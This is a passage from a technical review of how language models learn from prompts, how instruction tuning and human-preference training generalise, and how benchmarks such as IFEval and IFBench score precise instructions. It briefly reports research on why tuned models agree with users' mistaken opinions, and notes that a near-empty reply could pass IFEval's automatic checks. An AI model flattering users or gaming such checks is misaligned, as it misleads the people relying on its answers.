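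In the film review example, the two candidate tasks are normal and reversed labels. Suppose the prior odds are 9 to 1 for normal labels, and that under either task a label matches the task 90% of the time. A demonstration with a reversed label then has probability 0.1 under the normal task and 0.9 under the reversed one. After one such demonstration, the odds are 9 × 0.1 to 1 × 0.9, which is even. After two, they are 9 × 0.01 to 1 × 0.81, or 1 to 9.

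| Reversed demonstrations | Weight of normal task | Weight of reversed task | Probability of a reversed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 18% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 10% | 90% | 82% |
| 3 | 1% | 99% | 89% |

The last column is the weighted average from the formula. For example, after two demonstrations it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Xie and colleagues proved that this kind of inference finds the right task in a simplified setting where a hidden Markov model generates every document. In such a model, each hidden state depends only on the one before. As demonstrations accumulate, the weight of the true task approaches 1, provided that each demonstration carries more information about the task than the unnatural joins between demonstrations obscure. Longer inputs also reduce the error, because the inputs themselves are evidence about the task. This is consistent with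 Min and colleagues' finding that swapping the input text hurts performance. However, the proof assumes that the task in the prompt is one of those behind the pretraining text, so it doesn't cover new tasks.

The account fits the label experiments only with much stronger priors than those in the example. If someone assigns 16 labels by coin toss, at least nine will be reversed about 40% of the time. Nine reversed labels outnumber the correct ones by two, which in the example is enough to give the reversed task 90% of the weight, so random labels should have misled Min and colleagues' models far more often than they did. Lu and colleagues used 32 flipped demonstrations, which would multiply the odds for the reversed task by 9³², more than 10³⁰, yet small models did not switch. Such models must either give reversed labels almost no prior probability or treat each label as very weak evidence.

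A more direct test is whether the model satisfies the *martingale property*, meaning that it cannot expect its own beliefs to drift in a known direction. A Bayesian learner must satisfy it. In the example, the reversed task starts with a weight of 10%. A reversed label would raise this to 50% and a normal one would lower it to about 1%, but the average of the two outcomes, weighted by the probability of each label, is still 10%. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites work which found that language models violate this property and concluded that their in-context learning is not Bayesian. The formula may still be a useful approximation for tasks the model knows.

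### Copying with induction heads

Xie's formula describes what a model predicts, but not how the network computes it. Most language models are *transformers*, which represent each token as a list of numbers, or *vector*, at every layer. *Attention heads* move information between tokens. Each head assigns a weight to every earlier token and adds a weighted mixture of their information to the current token's vector.

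The best-understood mechanism for using the prompt is the *induction head*, which continues a repeated pattern. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how it works. Suppose a log contains "valve K7" and later the word "valve" again, and treat "K7" as one token:

1. A head in an earlier layer adds to each token's vector a record of the token before it. The vector for "K7" now contains the information "preceded by valve".
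2. At the second "valve", the induction head compares the current token with these records and gives most of its weight to "K7".
3. The head copies "K7" forward and raises its probability as the next token.

The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Olsson and colleagues suggested that a looser version, which matches similar tokens as well as identical ones, might account for most in-context learning. They found that induction heads form early in training, at the same time as models abruptly get better at using context. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. In small models, disabling the heads greatly reduced in-context learning, but for large models their evidence was only correlational.

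*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar tests on artificial token sequences. With their induction heads disabled, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted at chance level, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect.

But predicting repeated sequences differs from doing a task. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the difference between the loss on the 500th token of a text and the loss on the 50th, which shows how much a longer context helps in general. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, instead measured accuracy with ten demonstrations, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Disabling induction heads reduced this accuracy, but some of those heads also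 had a second role, described below. When Yin and Steinhardt spared these and disabled only the other induction heads, accuracy in models above a billion parameters fell no more than when they disabled heads at random.

### A task as a vector

The heads that did matter were those that carry a *function vector*, a compact representation of the task. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found these heads as follows, for tasks such as giving the opposite of a word:

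1. Run the model on many prompts with correct demonstrations and record each head's average output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers among the demonstrations, so that the model often fails.
3. Run the shuffled prompts again. Each time, replace one head's output with its recorded average and measure how much the probability of the correct answer recovers.
4. Select the heads with the largest effect across tasks and add up their average outputs for one task. The sum is that task's function vector.

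In GPT-J, ten of the 448 heads were enough. Todd and colleagues then added the function vector to the model's own vector for the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives the percentage correct over six simple tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and single-word translation. It includes only questions that the model could answer with ten correct demonstrations.

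| Model | No demonstrations | With function vector | Shuffled demonstrations | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After the words 'The word "x", means', GPT-J produced the opposite of x 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% of the time with it.

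Since the vector is an average over prompts about many different words, it can hardly contain the opposite of each new one. The opposites must come from the model's weights, and the vector only triggers a procedure the model already had. For simple tasks like these, that is strong evidence that the model recognises the task. The column for shuffled demonstrations also qualifies Min and colleagues' finding. GPT-J kept only 39% of the answers it got right with correct pairs, so the pairing seems to matter more when the answer could be any word than when it is one of a few labels.

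Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads begin as induction heads and change later in training, but they found none that changed the other way. They speculate that simple copying helps the network develop the more abstract mechanism.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, worked out how separate demonstrations combine into one function vector. For each demonstration, they blocked the last token's access to all the others and recorded the resulting vector. A weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the vector for the full prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, where 1 means the same direction. The sum also had most of the full vector's effect on the answers. Their main results are for Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and prompts with 3 to 10 demonstrations.

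Some demonstrations are ambiguous. "Table → table", for instance, fits both translation into French and copying. In prompts that mixed ambiguous and clear demonstrations, the function-vector heads weighted the clear ones more heavily. This difference grew when Wang and colleagues let information pass between the demonstrations before the heads combined them.

The Bayesian calculation has a similar structure. Each demonstration multiplies the odds of one task over the other, so the contributions add on a logarithmic scale, and a demonstration that fits both tasks equally well contributes nothing. The match is imperfect because, in ordinary prompts, the heads gave later demonstrations more weight, although the order carries no information about the task.

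### Regression inside the network

It is hard to be sure that a language task is new to a model, because nobody knows exactly what the pretraining text contained. Many researchers therefore train small transformers from scratch on *linear regression*. Each prompt has its own hidden list of numbers, w, and contains pairs (x, y) in which y is the dot product w · x, sometimes with a little noise. To predict y for a new x, the network has to infer w from the pairs.

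The usual way to fit w is *gradient descent*, which starts from a guess and repeatedly changes it in the direction that reduces the squared error. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that an attention layer can carry out one such step during its *forward pass*, the ordinary computation of a prediction, in which no weight changes. Starting from a guess of zero, one step with N pairs and step size η leads to the prediction

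ŷ = (η/N) × Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_new)

An attention head can compute this sum directly, with xᵢ · x_new as the weight for pair i and yᵢ as the information it copies. Take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), which follow the rule y = 2x, and the new input 3. The weights are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6, and the sum is 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30. With η = 0.4, the prediction is 0.2 × 30 = 6, which is correct. The step size was chosen here to give the exact answer in one step, but a trained network learns a suitable value from its training tasks.

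When von Oswald and colleagues trained one-layer networks on such problems, the learned weights were almost identical to those in their construction. Networks with more layers behaved like several steps of an improved form of gradient descent. But the match holds for a simplified network that leaves out softmax, the function standard transformers use to make all attention weights positive and force them to add up to 1.

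Papers disagree about which method trained networks use. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) proves that transformers can implement both gradient descent and *ridge regression*, a formula that finds w in one calculation and keeps its values small. In its experiments, the method that best matched a trained network depended on the number of layers and the amount of noise. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that they use a second-order method, which also takes account of the curvature of the error and so needs fewer steps than gradient descent. All these accounts describe task learning in the full sense, because the network fits a rule to the pairs.

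### How many tasks must pretraining contain?

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used regression to find out when a network can do tasks absent from its training. They drew a fixed set of M hidden vectors w, each with eight numbers and each defining one task, and trained transformers only on prompts of up to 16 pairs from those M tasks. Then they tested the networks on new vectors.

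Two ideal methods served as yardsticks. One treats the M training tasks as the only candidates and averages over them, with weights that depend on how well each explains the pairs. This is the Bayesian formula again, and it gives the lowest possible error on the training tasks. The other is ridge regression, which is the best method when w can be any vector from the normal distribution that produced the training tasks:

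w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here X holds the inputs of the demonstrations, y their targets and σ² the variance of the noise, while I is the identity matrix.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the average over known tasks and did badly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, or roughly 16,000 to 33,000. Below it, more training data from the same tasks made the network rely more on those tasks, while above it the extra data improved its performance on new ones. Larger networks and longer vectors raised the threshold, and *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, lowered it.

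This success is puzzling, because training only ever rewards good predictions on the M known tasks, and a network that does well on new tasks gives up some accuracy on the old ones. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, offer an explanation. They studied the same problem with kernel regression, a classical method simple enough for theory to predict what it learns and in which order. As the training data grow, it goes through three phases:

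1. It learns the average of the training tasks and applies that to every prompt.
2. It learns a term proportional to Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_new), the same sum as in one step of gradient descent. This works for any w, so the error on new tasks reaches its lowest point.
3. It learns further terms that depend on finer statistical details of the training tasks. Its predictions shift towards the tasks it knows, and the error on new ones rises again.

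On this account, the general method is an unfinished version of the memorised one, and the network generalises until it learns the rest. Turnbull and Simon tested the idea on 12-layer transformers trained on 256 tasks each. The sets of tasks differed in their *kurtosis*, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. With the kurtosis of an ordinary random sample, the transformer first generalised and then began to memorise. When they reduced the kurtosis to 30%, memorisation started later, and when they removed it, the transformer kept generalising throughout training.

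The number of tasks may therefore matter less than Raventós and colleagues thought. A large random sample of tasks helps because its statistics are close to those of the full distribution, and a small but well-chosen set can do the same. In one experiment, a simple network with fixed internal features generalised almost perfectly from four training tasks and had not begun to memorise them after a billion samples.

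### From toy networks to language models

Turnbull and Simon limit their results to linear regression with normally distributed inputs and leave natural language to later work. Nobody can count the tasks in a pretraining text or compute the ideal prediction for them, so nobody can tell which side of a threshold a language model is on. Developers can add tasks through instruction tuning, but the figure of 2¹⁴ does not apply to language.

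The idea that language models run gradient descent on their demonstrations has little support so far. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, point out that the toy networks are trained specifically to learn in context, whereas language models acquire the ability as a by-product of their training. They also argue that the weights in the theoretical constructions differ from those of real models. In LLaMA-7B, they compared putting demonstrations in the prompt with running gradient descent on the same demonstrations. The two methods changed the model's predictions in different ways and differed in how sensitive they were to the order of the demonstrations.

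The ability to learn from examples carries over better than the explanation for it. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, gave Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters up to 49 pairs of inputs and outputs from random mathematical functions, written as plain text. The functions were new, so they cannot have been in the pretraining data. The researchers compared the models with two benchmarks, one for copying and one for learning. The first was a rule that returns the output of the nearest known input, and the second was *Gaussian process regression*, a statistical method that was given the exact family of functions that had produced the data. The models' errors were well below those of the copying rule and generally approached those of the Gaussian process as the number of pairs grew. The two larger models did better than the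 smallest but did not differ from each other.

These language models therefore do more than recognise a task or copy a nearby answer, at least for functions of one to four numbers. They are also biased towards some functions over others, and fine-tuning on smooth functions shifted that bias towards smoothness. The ability looks more limited for larger problems, since extra rows in Dong and colleagues' tables helped OpenAI's general models far less than they helped a random forest.

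## Why does training on instructions help with tasks the model has never seen?

The small networks that Raventós and colleagues trained on regression could handle new tasks once their training had covered enough different ones. Instruction tuning relies on something similar in language. After tuning on dozens or thousands of tasks, a model often gets better at other tasks too. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, tested this at Google in four steps:

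1. *Collect tasks.* They took 62 existing datasets and sorted them into 12 clusters by type, such as translation, sentiment analysis and questions about a passage.
2. *Phrase them as instructions.* For each dataset they wrote ten templates, such as "Please translate this sentence to French". Up to three of the ten turned the task around, for instance by asking for a film review instead of asking whether a review is favourable.
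3. *Fine-tune.* A pretrained model with 137 billion parameters learned to produce the right answer after each instruction. This took less than 2% as many training steps as pretraining.
4. *Test on a cluster left out of training.* To test whether the model could judge if one sentence follows from another, they trained a version without any dataset of that type. They also left out the paraphrase datasets, which are similar.

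They called the tuned model FLAN. With no examples in the prompt and its best template, it beat GPT-3 without examples on 20 of 25 datasets, and on 10 datasets it beat GPT-3 with examples. A cleaner comparison is with the same network before tuning. Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *OPT-IML*, list both sets of zero-shot scores for 15 held-out datasets, including these:

| Held-out dataset | Before tuning | FLAN |
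|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 41.8 | 77.4 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 42.0 | 61.7 |
| CB (does one sentence follow from another?) | 42.9 | 64.1 |
| ANLI, round 1 (the same, but harder) | 39.6 | 47.7 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a passage) | 81.0 | 80.2 |
| Winogrande (pronouns) | 68.3 | 67.3 |
| Average of all 15 | 52.5 | 62.3 |

Winogrande is one of seven common-sense and pronoun tasks that amount to finishing a sentence or paragraph. FLAN's instruction tuning improved results on only three of them. Wei and colleagues concluded that tuning does not help when the task is already next-token prediction, because the instruction adds almost nothing.

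Practice on many tasks did not explain the gains by itself. Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on the same data without instructions, and again with only the task and dataset names before each input. Both versions did much worse on held-out tasks than the version trained with instructions. The version without instructions was at a disadvantage because it first saw instructions during the test, but the version trained with names did badly even when the test also used dataset names.

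### Does it take a very large model?

Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment on models of five sizes. Tuning raised scores on held-out tasks for the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but lowered them for the models with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion. As a possible explanation, Wei and colleagues suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks might use up a small model's whole capacity, while a large model has room left to learn how to follow instructions in general.

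*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) soon cast doubt on the threshold. Its model, T0, was an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, an earlier Google model, tuned with four types of task held out. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets, although GPT-3 is 16 times larger. Tuning also improved a 3-billion-parameter version.

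Sanh and colleagues pointed to two differences from FLAN. T5 had spent most of its pretraining filling in missing pieces of text, and it uses one part of the network to read the input and another to write the answer. Their prompts were also more varied, because 36 volunteers wrote them. In one prompt, the user poses as a Quora administrator deciding whether to merge two questions. More prompts per dataset improved T0's scores on held-out tasks, whereas extra templates had made almost no difference to FLAN.

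Later studies did not confirm the threshold. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, found that scores on held-out tasks rose steadily across all five sizes of T5, up to 11 billion parameters. The gains do not depend on T5's design either. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tuned LLaMA-7B, which reads and writes from left to right as FLAN does. Its accuracy on held-out classification tasks rose from 4.4% to 59.2%.

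That last gain is smaller than it looks. The untuned LLaMA received prompts written for tuned models and often failed to answer in the required form, whereas Wei and colleagues gave their untuned network GPT-3's prompts, which suit next-token prediction. Still, the evidence that small models can benefit is strong. Nobody has fully explained why FLAN's 8-billion-parameter version got worse, but the capacity explanation looks doubtful. Longpre, Hou and colleagues (*The Flan Collection*, 2023) tuned T5-Base, which has only about 250 million parameters, and its scores on held-out tasks were still improving at more than 1,800 training tasks.

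### More tasks or more examples of each?

Super-NaturalInstructions is a collection of 1,616 tasks in 76 categories. Its task definitions average 57 words, compared with 8 for FLAN's instructions. Wang and colleagues held out 12 categories and trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on 757 English tasks from the rest. The resulting model, Tk-Instruct, scored 62.0 on 119 held-out English tasks using ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. T5 scored 30.2 before this tuning, barely above the 28.5 for copying the answer from a demonstration in the prompt. A model trained directly on the held-out tasks scored 74.3, so tuning on other tasks closed about 70% of the gap between untuned T5 and direct training.

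Wang and colleagues then varied one quantity at a time. The score rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training tasks, so each doubling added about the same number of points. It rose the same way with model size. More examples of each task added very little, and the gains stopped at 64 per task.

Training on a wider variety of tasks can therefore make up for a smaller model. T5-large, with 770 million parameters, scored 48.0 after training on 757 tasks. T5-3B, which is about four times the size, scored 48.4 after training on 128. Adding tasks is attractive to developers because they pay for the extra tasks once, but pay for a larger model every time someone uses it.

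Longpre and colleagues found that scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, showed the same logarithmic rise as the number of training tasks grew to 1,836, except for the smallest T5 model, which peaked earlier. Scores on tasks included in the training peaked at around 200 tasks and then slipped, because each new task left less room for the old ones. Longpre and colleagues warned against simply counting tasks, since many from one source may add little. Including demonstrations in as few as 5% of the training prompts improved the model's performance even on prompts without demonstrations.

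Iyer and colleagues combined eight collections into nearly 2,000 tasks and tested three kinds of generalisation: to new examples of a training task, to new tasks in a familiar category, and to categories absent from training. To keep test material out of the training set, they inspected about 14,000 pairs of tasks that shared text. They tuned a 30-billion-parameter version of OPT, an open model similar to GPT-3, on 16 to 1,024 tasks. Training on more tasks improved performance on new tasks and new categories but did not affect performance on new examples of training tasks.

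Adding whole categories gave a less clear result, as scores improved without demonstrations but tended to fall with them. The smallest set in that experiment already contained 673 tasks, so there was less left to gain.

Instruction tuning also made examples in the prompt less useful. Across 14 standard tests, adding 32 examples raised the average score of the 175-billion-parameter OPT by 8.5 points before tuning and by 2.1 points after it. This supports the suspicion that examples helped GPT-3 partly by indicating what the user wanted.

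### A controlled test of variety

Real tasks overlap in ways that are hard to measure, so Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) used a toy problem in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*. Each instruction is a rule for replacing one string of letters with another. Given the rule "ab → q" and the input "cabd", the correct output is "cqd". The researchers trained small networks from scratch on a million examples and varied only the number of different rules among them. Then they tested the networks on rules not in the training set.

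Networks trained on fewer than 300 rules never generalised, even with thousands of examples of each. Those trained on 1,000 or more always did, even when each rule appeared only a handful of times. The change came abruptly at around 400 rules. As in the regression experiments, the network learned the general procedure only when it was trained on enough tasks, and otherwise learned each task separately.

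The kind of variety also mattered. Zhang and colleagues restricted the training rules to strings with a particular pattern, such as repeated letters ("aaabbbccc") or mirrored sequences. Networks that had seen only one pattern scored zero on less restricted strings, however many rules they had learned. Networks trained on a mixture of three patterns succeeded if they had seen more than 500 rules. The pretrained model Llama 2 also needed many instructions to learn a harder version, in which it had to replace a word and then encrypt it. In *Only-IF*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) found that variety within a narrow domain was not enough for robust generalisation with real instruction data either. Training a specialist model on material from outside its field improved the model significantly.

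The figure of 400 applies only to this puzzle. A network trained from scratch has to learn everything from its rules, while a pretrained language model can already translate and summarise to some degree. That may be why a few dozen datasets were enough for FLAN.

### Learning from human preferences

Research datasets are a poor match for what people ask a language model to do. In the prompts that OpenAI's customers sent, classification and question answering made up only about 18%, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. There is rarely a single correct answer to such requests. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, therefore trained GPT-3 on customers' prompts and the judgements of about 40 contractors. The result was InstructGPT, and its training had three stages:

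1. *Demonstrations.* The contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned from them by ordinary fine-tuning.
2. *A reward model.* For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. A separate network learned to give each response a number, its reward, so that better responses got higher numbers.
3. *Reinforcement learning.* The model responded to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the responses, and training made high-scoring ones more probable.

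If responses A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the reward model puts the probability that a contractor prefers A at

p(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

With rewards of 2 and 1, the probability of choosing the higher-reward response is about 0.73. Training raises the probability of the choices the contractors made. A single ranking of nine responses provides 36 pairs for training.

In the third stage, training maximises the average of

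r(prompt, response) − β × log [p_new(response | prompt) / p_old(response | prompt)]

Here p_old is the model after the first stage and p_new is the model being trained. The second term, weighted by β, penalises p_new for moving too far from p_old. Without it, training could drift towards strange responses that the reward model scores too highly. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in some ordinary pretraining text, which reduced the drop in performance on standard tests that reinforcement learning caused.

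Contractors preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3. The test prompts came from customers who had contributed no training data but used the same service as those who had, so these results are mainly evidence that InstructGPT generalises to new requests of familiar kinds.

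Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with versions of GPT-3 that they fine-tuned on the FLAN and T0 datasets. Contractors preferred InstructGPT 78% and 79% of the time, respectively. But on the held-out tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions, the much smaller Tk-Instruct scored 62.0 and InstructGPT scored 52.1. Each model did best on requests similar to those in its training, even though the particular tasks or prompts were new.

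There were some signs that the training helped even with kinds of input that were rare in the fine-tuning data, which was more than 96% English and included very little code. When Ouyang and colleagues asked in French for a story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote one, while GPT-3 produced more requests for stories. When they asked what a list in a short program was for, GPT-3 replied with four multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT gave an explanation that was not quite correct.

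These examples are only illustrations, because Ouyang and colleagues picked the prompts by hand and did not measure how often the model succeeded. They noticed that InstructGPT often replied in English to instructions in other languages. GPT-3 could already do the French and programming tasks with more careful prompting, so InstructGPT may not have gained any skill in either. The training seems to have made it treat more kinds of text as requests to carry out. It still struggled with requests that combined several explicit conditions, the kind of weakness that the IFEval and IFBench tests measure.

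### Do models learn only the form of the answer?

Kung and Peng suggested instead that a tuned model may mainly learn what an answer should look like, and score higher because it stops giving answers that the scoring program cannot accept.

Before tuning, only 27% of T5-large's answers on held-out classification tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions were among the allowed labels, and 13% were correct. After tuning on one example per training task, 97% were allowed labels and 43% were correct. With 200 examples per task, 52% were correct. Picking an allowed label at random scored 42.6%, so by this measure, such guessing would have achieved about three quarters of the total gain.

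Kung and Peng also damaged the instructions used in training. In one experiment, they cut each task definition down to the list of possible labels, or deleted it if the task had no such list. Models trained on these definitions did almost as well as those trained on the originals. In another experiment, they gave examples in which the answers did not match the inputs. Models trained on these examples also did almost as well as those trained on the originals, as long as there were no more than 50 training instances per task.

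This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each experiment left another source of information intact. When Kung and Peng damaged the definitions, the prompts still contained two correct examples from which the model could work out the task. When they damaged the examples, the definition was still there. Wang and colleagues had compared the two sources separately on T5-3B, with the same type of prompt in training and testing:

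| Information about the task | Score on held-out tasks |
|---|---|
| Name of the dataset and task category | 21.2 |
| Definition | 45.0 |
| Two examples | 49.3 |
| Definition and two examples | 54.3 |

Adding a definition raises the score by almost 24 points on its own but by only 5 when two examples accompany it. That would explain much of why removing it did so little harm in Kung and Peng's experiment. Their results for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B tuned on responses from an OpenAI model, support this explanation. Shortening the definitions at test time lowered Alpaca's score by 3 points on classification but by almost 10 on tasks that required free text, where no list of labels hints at the answer.

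Some tests don't require the model to write its answer in the right form. For T0, Sanh and colleagues compared the probabilities of the allowed answers and took the highest. T0 still beat the untuned T5 on all 11 held-out datasets with the same prompts. Iyer and colleagues scored classification in the same way. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, tuning raised the accuracy of the 175-billion-parameter OPT from 60.3% to 84.8%, although the tuning included no task of that category. This method does not remove every effect of form, because an untuned model may favour one label whatever the question, but a gain of over 24 points on a two-way choice is hard to attribute to form alone.

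Kung and Peng's objection holds for some published comparisons. T0 scored 32.3 on Super-NaturalInstructions, against 62.0 for Tk-Instruct. Kung and Peng found that a third of T0's classification answers were not among the allowed labels. When they restricted T0 to those labels, its accuracy rose from 34% to 51%. Iyer and colleagues saw a similar effect when they added a small amount of dialogue to OPT's training data. Scores on some held-out tasks dropped, largely because the model stopped answering in the required form.

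Learning the output format therefore explains much of the gain when models are small, tuning data is limited and scoring is strict, but much less of it elsewhere. Kung and Peng tested no models above 7 billion parameters and none trained with human preferences. The string-rewriting networks could not have succeeded by learning a format, because only the instruction contained the new rule.

### What changes inside the model

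According to the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, a model gains almost all its knowledge and skill in pretraining, and later training, such as instruction tuning, teaches it which formats to use with people. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reviews the dispute over this idea. Supporters note that a little data, changes to a few weights or even a suitable prompt can be enough to adapt a model. Critics reply that scores on many tasks keep rising through extensive fine-tuning, which they would not expect if the model already had the skill. The two sides also mean different things by "knowledge" and "capabilities".

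Comparisons of models before and after tuning partly support the hypothesis. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) compared the tasks that tuned models could solve with those that untuned models could solve from examples in the prompt. The results suggest that tuned models still depend on patterns in their pretraining data. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) reports that the tuned and untuned versions of Google's Gemma-2-9B processed ordinary web text in much the same way at every depth, but that their later layers differed when the input was an instruction.

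Studies of single mechanisms also find that tuning keeps existing components but changes their influence. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) studied the attention heads that affect whether a model follows the prompt or its own knowledge when the two conflict. In three families of models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, tuning preserved these heads but changed the balance between prompt and knowledge. Tuned models were much more likely than untuned ones to reject a short false statement in the prompt, which fits the earlier finding that Flan-PaLM was worse than PaLM at following flipped labels. The difference between tuned and untuned models disappeared when the same false claim came as a coherent passage with supporting evidence.

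*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined why a tuned model agrees with a user's mistaken opinion. In Llama-3.1-8B, 16 of the 20 most important attention heads were the same before and after tuning. The average effect of the strongest heads in the earlier layers more than doubled, from 0.051 to 0.116.

Instruction tuning does not help with every task, as FLAN's results on sentence completion showed. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The untuned models were slightly better at choosing "a" or "an" to suit the word they were about to write, a choice that comes up constantly in ordinary text. The tuned models were clearly better at choosing "is" or "are" to suit the answer to a sum, probably because instruction data contain a lot of mathematics.

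*Represented but misread* (2026) provides the best evidence against a purely superficial effect. It covers all the training that follows pretraining, including reinforcement learning. After this training, the models made worse judgements about a text, even though their internal representation of it still held the information they needed. Part of the cause was in the early layers, where training had changed how the models used the text when processing the question, so the change went well beyond the format of the answer.

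## How well do models follow precise instructions, and does the skill carry over to new ones?

A request to a language model often combines a task, such as explaining a fault, with limits on the answer's length, wording or layout. A model can do the task and ignore the limits, or keep to the limits and neglect the task. Researchers call the limits *constraints*, and they usually test constraints that a short program can check, so that nobody has to judge the answer. Suppose the pump firm sends this prompt:

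```
Write a note to the site manager explaining why pump 4 is off.
Answer with at most 40 words.
Do not use any commas.
Finish with this exact phrase: Do not restart it.
```

The model's reply opens with the line "Sure, here is the note:" and continues: "The coupling on pump 4 is worn and the pump is shaking. We stopped it at noon to protect the motor. Do not restart it." The last sentence is in bold, marked by two asterisks on each side.

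| Constraint | What the program does | Strict check | Loose check |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 40 words | Counts the words | Pass (30 words) | Pass |
| No commas | Searches for a comma | Fail (after "Sure") | Pass without the first line |
| Exact final phrase | Compares the phrase with the end of the reply | Fail (asterisks follow it) | Pass without the asterisks |

These constraints and both kinds of check come from IFEval, a benchmark that Zhou, Lu and colleagues built at Google and described in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). The loose check tries eight versions of a reply, made by keeping or removing its first line, its last line and its asterisks, and counts a constraint as met if any version meets it. The usual headline score is the share of prompts for which the model meets every constraint, so this reply fails under the strict check and passes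 under the loose one.

A reply that consisted only of "Do not restart it." would pass all three strict checks without explaining anything.

### From IFEval to IFBench

IFEval has 25 types of constraint and 541 prompts. According to *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026), 305 of the prompts contain one constraint, 179 contain two and 57 contain three. In 2023, GPT-4 met every constraint in 76.9% of prompts under the strict check. By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80%.

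In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (July 2025), Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues tested whether this skill extended to other constraints. Their benchmark, IFBench, keeps IFEval's set-up but has 58 new types of constraint, which they attached to 300 unpublished requests from real chatbot users. One constraint requires the last word of each sentence to become the first word of the next. Another requires two statements for every question. Leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet scored below 50%. Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that most models had *overfitted* to IFEval, meaning they had learned its small set of constraints without gaining an equally good general skill.

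The drop alone is weak evidence for this, because Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately chose difficult constraints. One was to alternate between words with odd and even numbers of syllables, which many people would also struggle to do. One of their training experiments is more convincing. They trained a model on IFEval's types of constraint but with different numbers, for example limits of 20 to 40 sentences where the test had limits of 1 to 20. This model consistently scored lower than one trained on the numbers in the test.

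Small changes in wording also affect whether a model follows an instruction. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites a test that counts an IFEval task as solved only if the model also solves close variants of it, such as paraphrases. Scores fell by up to 61.8%, and by 18.3% for GPT-5, the most robust model. Some of that fall is inevitable, since a model has to succeed several times instead of once.

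### Training with automatic rewards

A program that checks constraints can also provide the reward in reinforcement learning. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 further types of constraint for training, called IFTrain, and combined them with IFEval's 25. The model wrote 16 replies to each prompt, and the program scored them by the constraints they met. The table shows the results for Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters that already had instruction tuning and training on preferences:

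| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| – layout | 35.2 | 64.3 |
| – counting | 45.3 | 53.1 |
| – choice and position of words | 7.0 | 48.1 |
| – sentences | 13.3 | 36.7 |

Training on several constraints per prompt, up to five or six, worked better than training on one, although IFBench prompts never contain more than two. A wider variety of constraints also helped, much as a wider variety of tasks helps instruction tuning.

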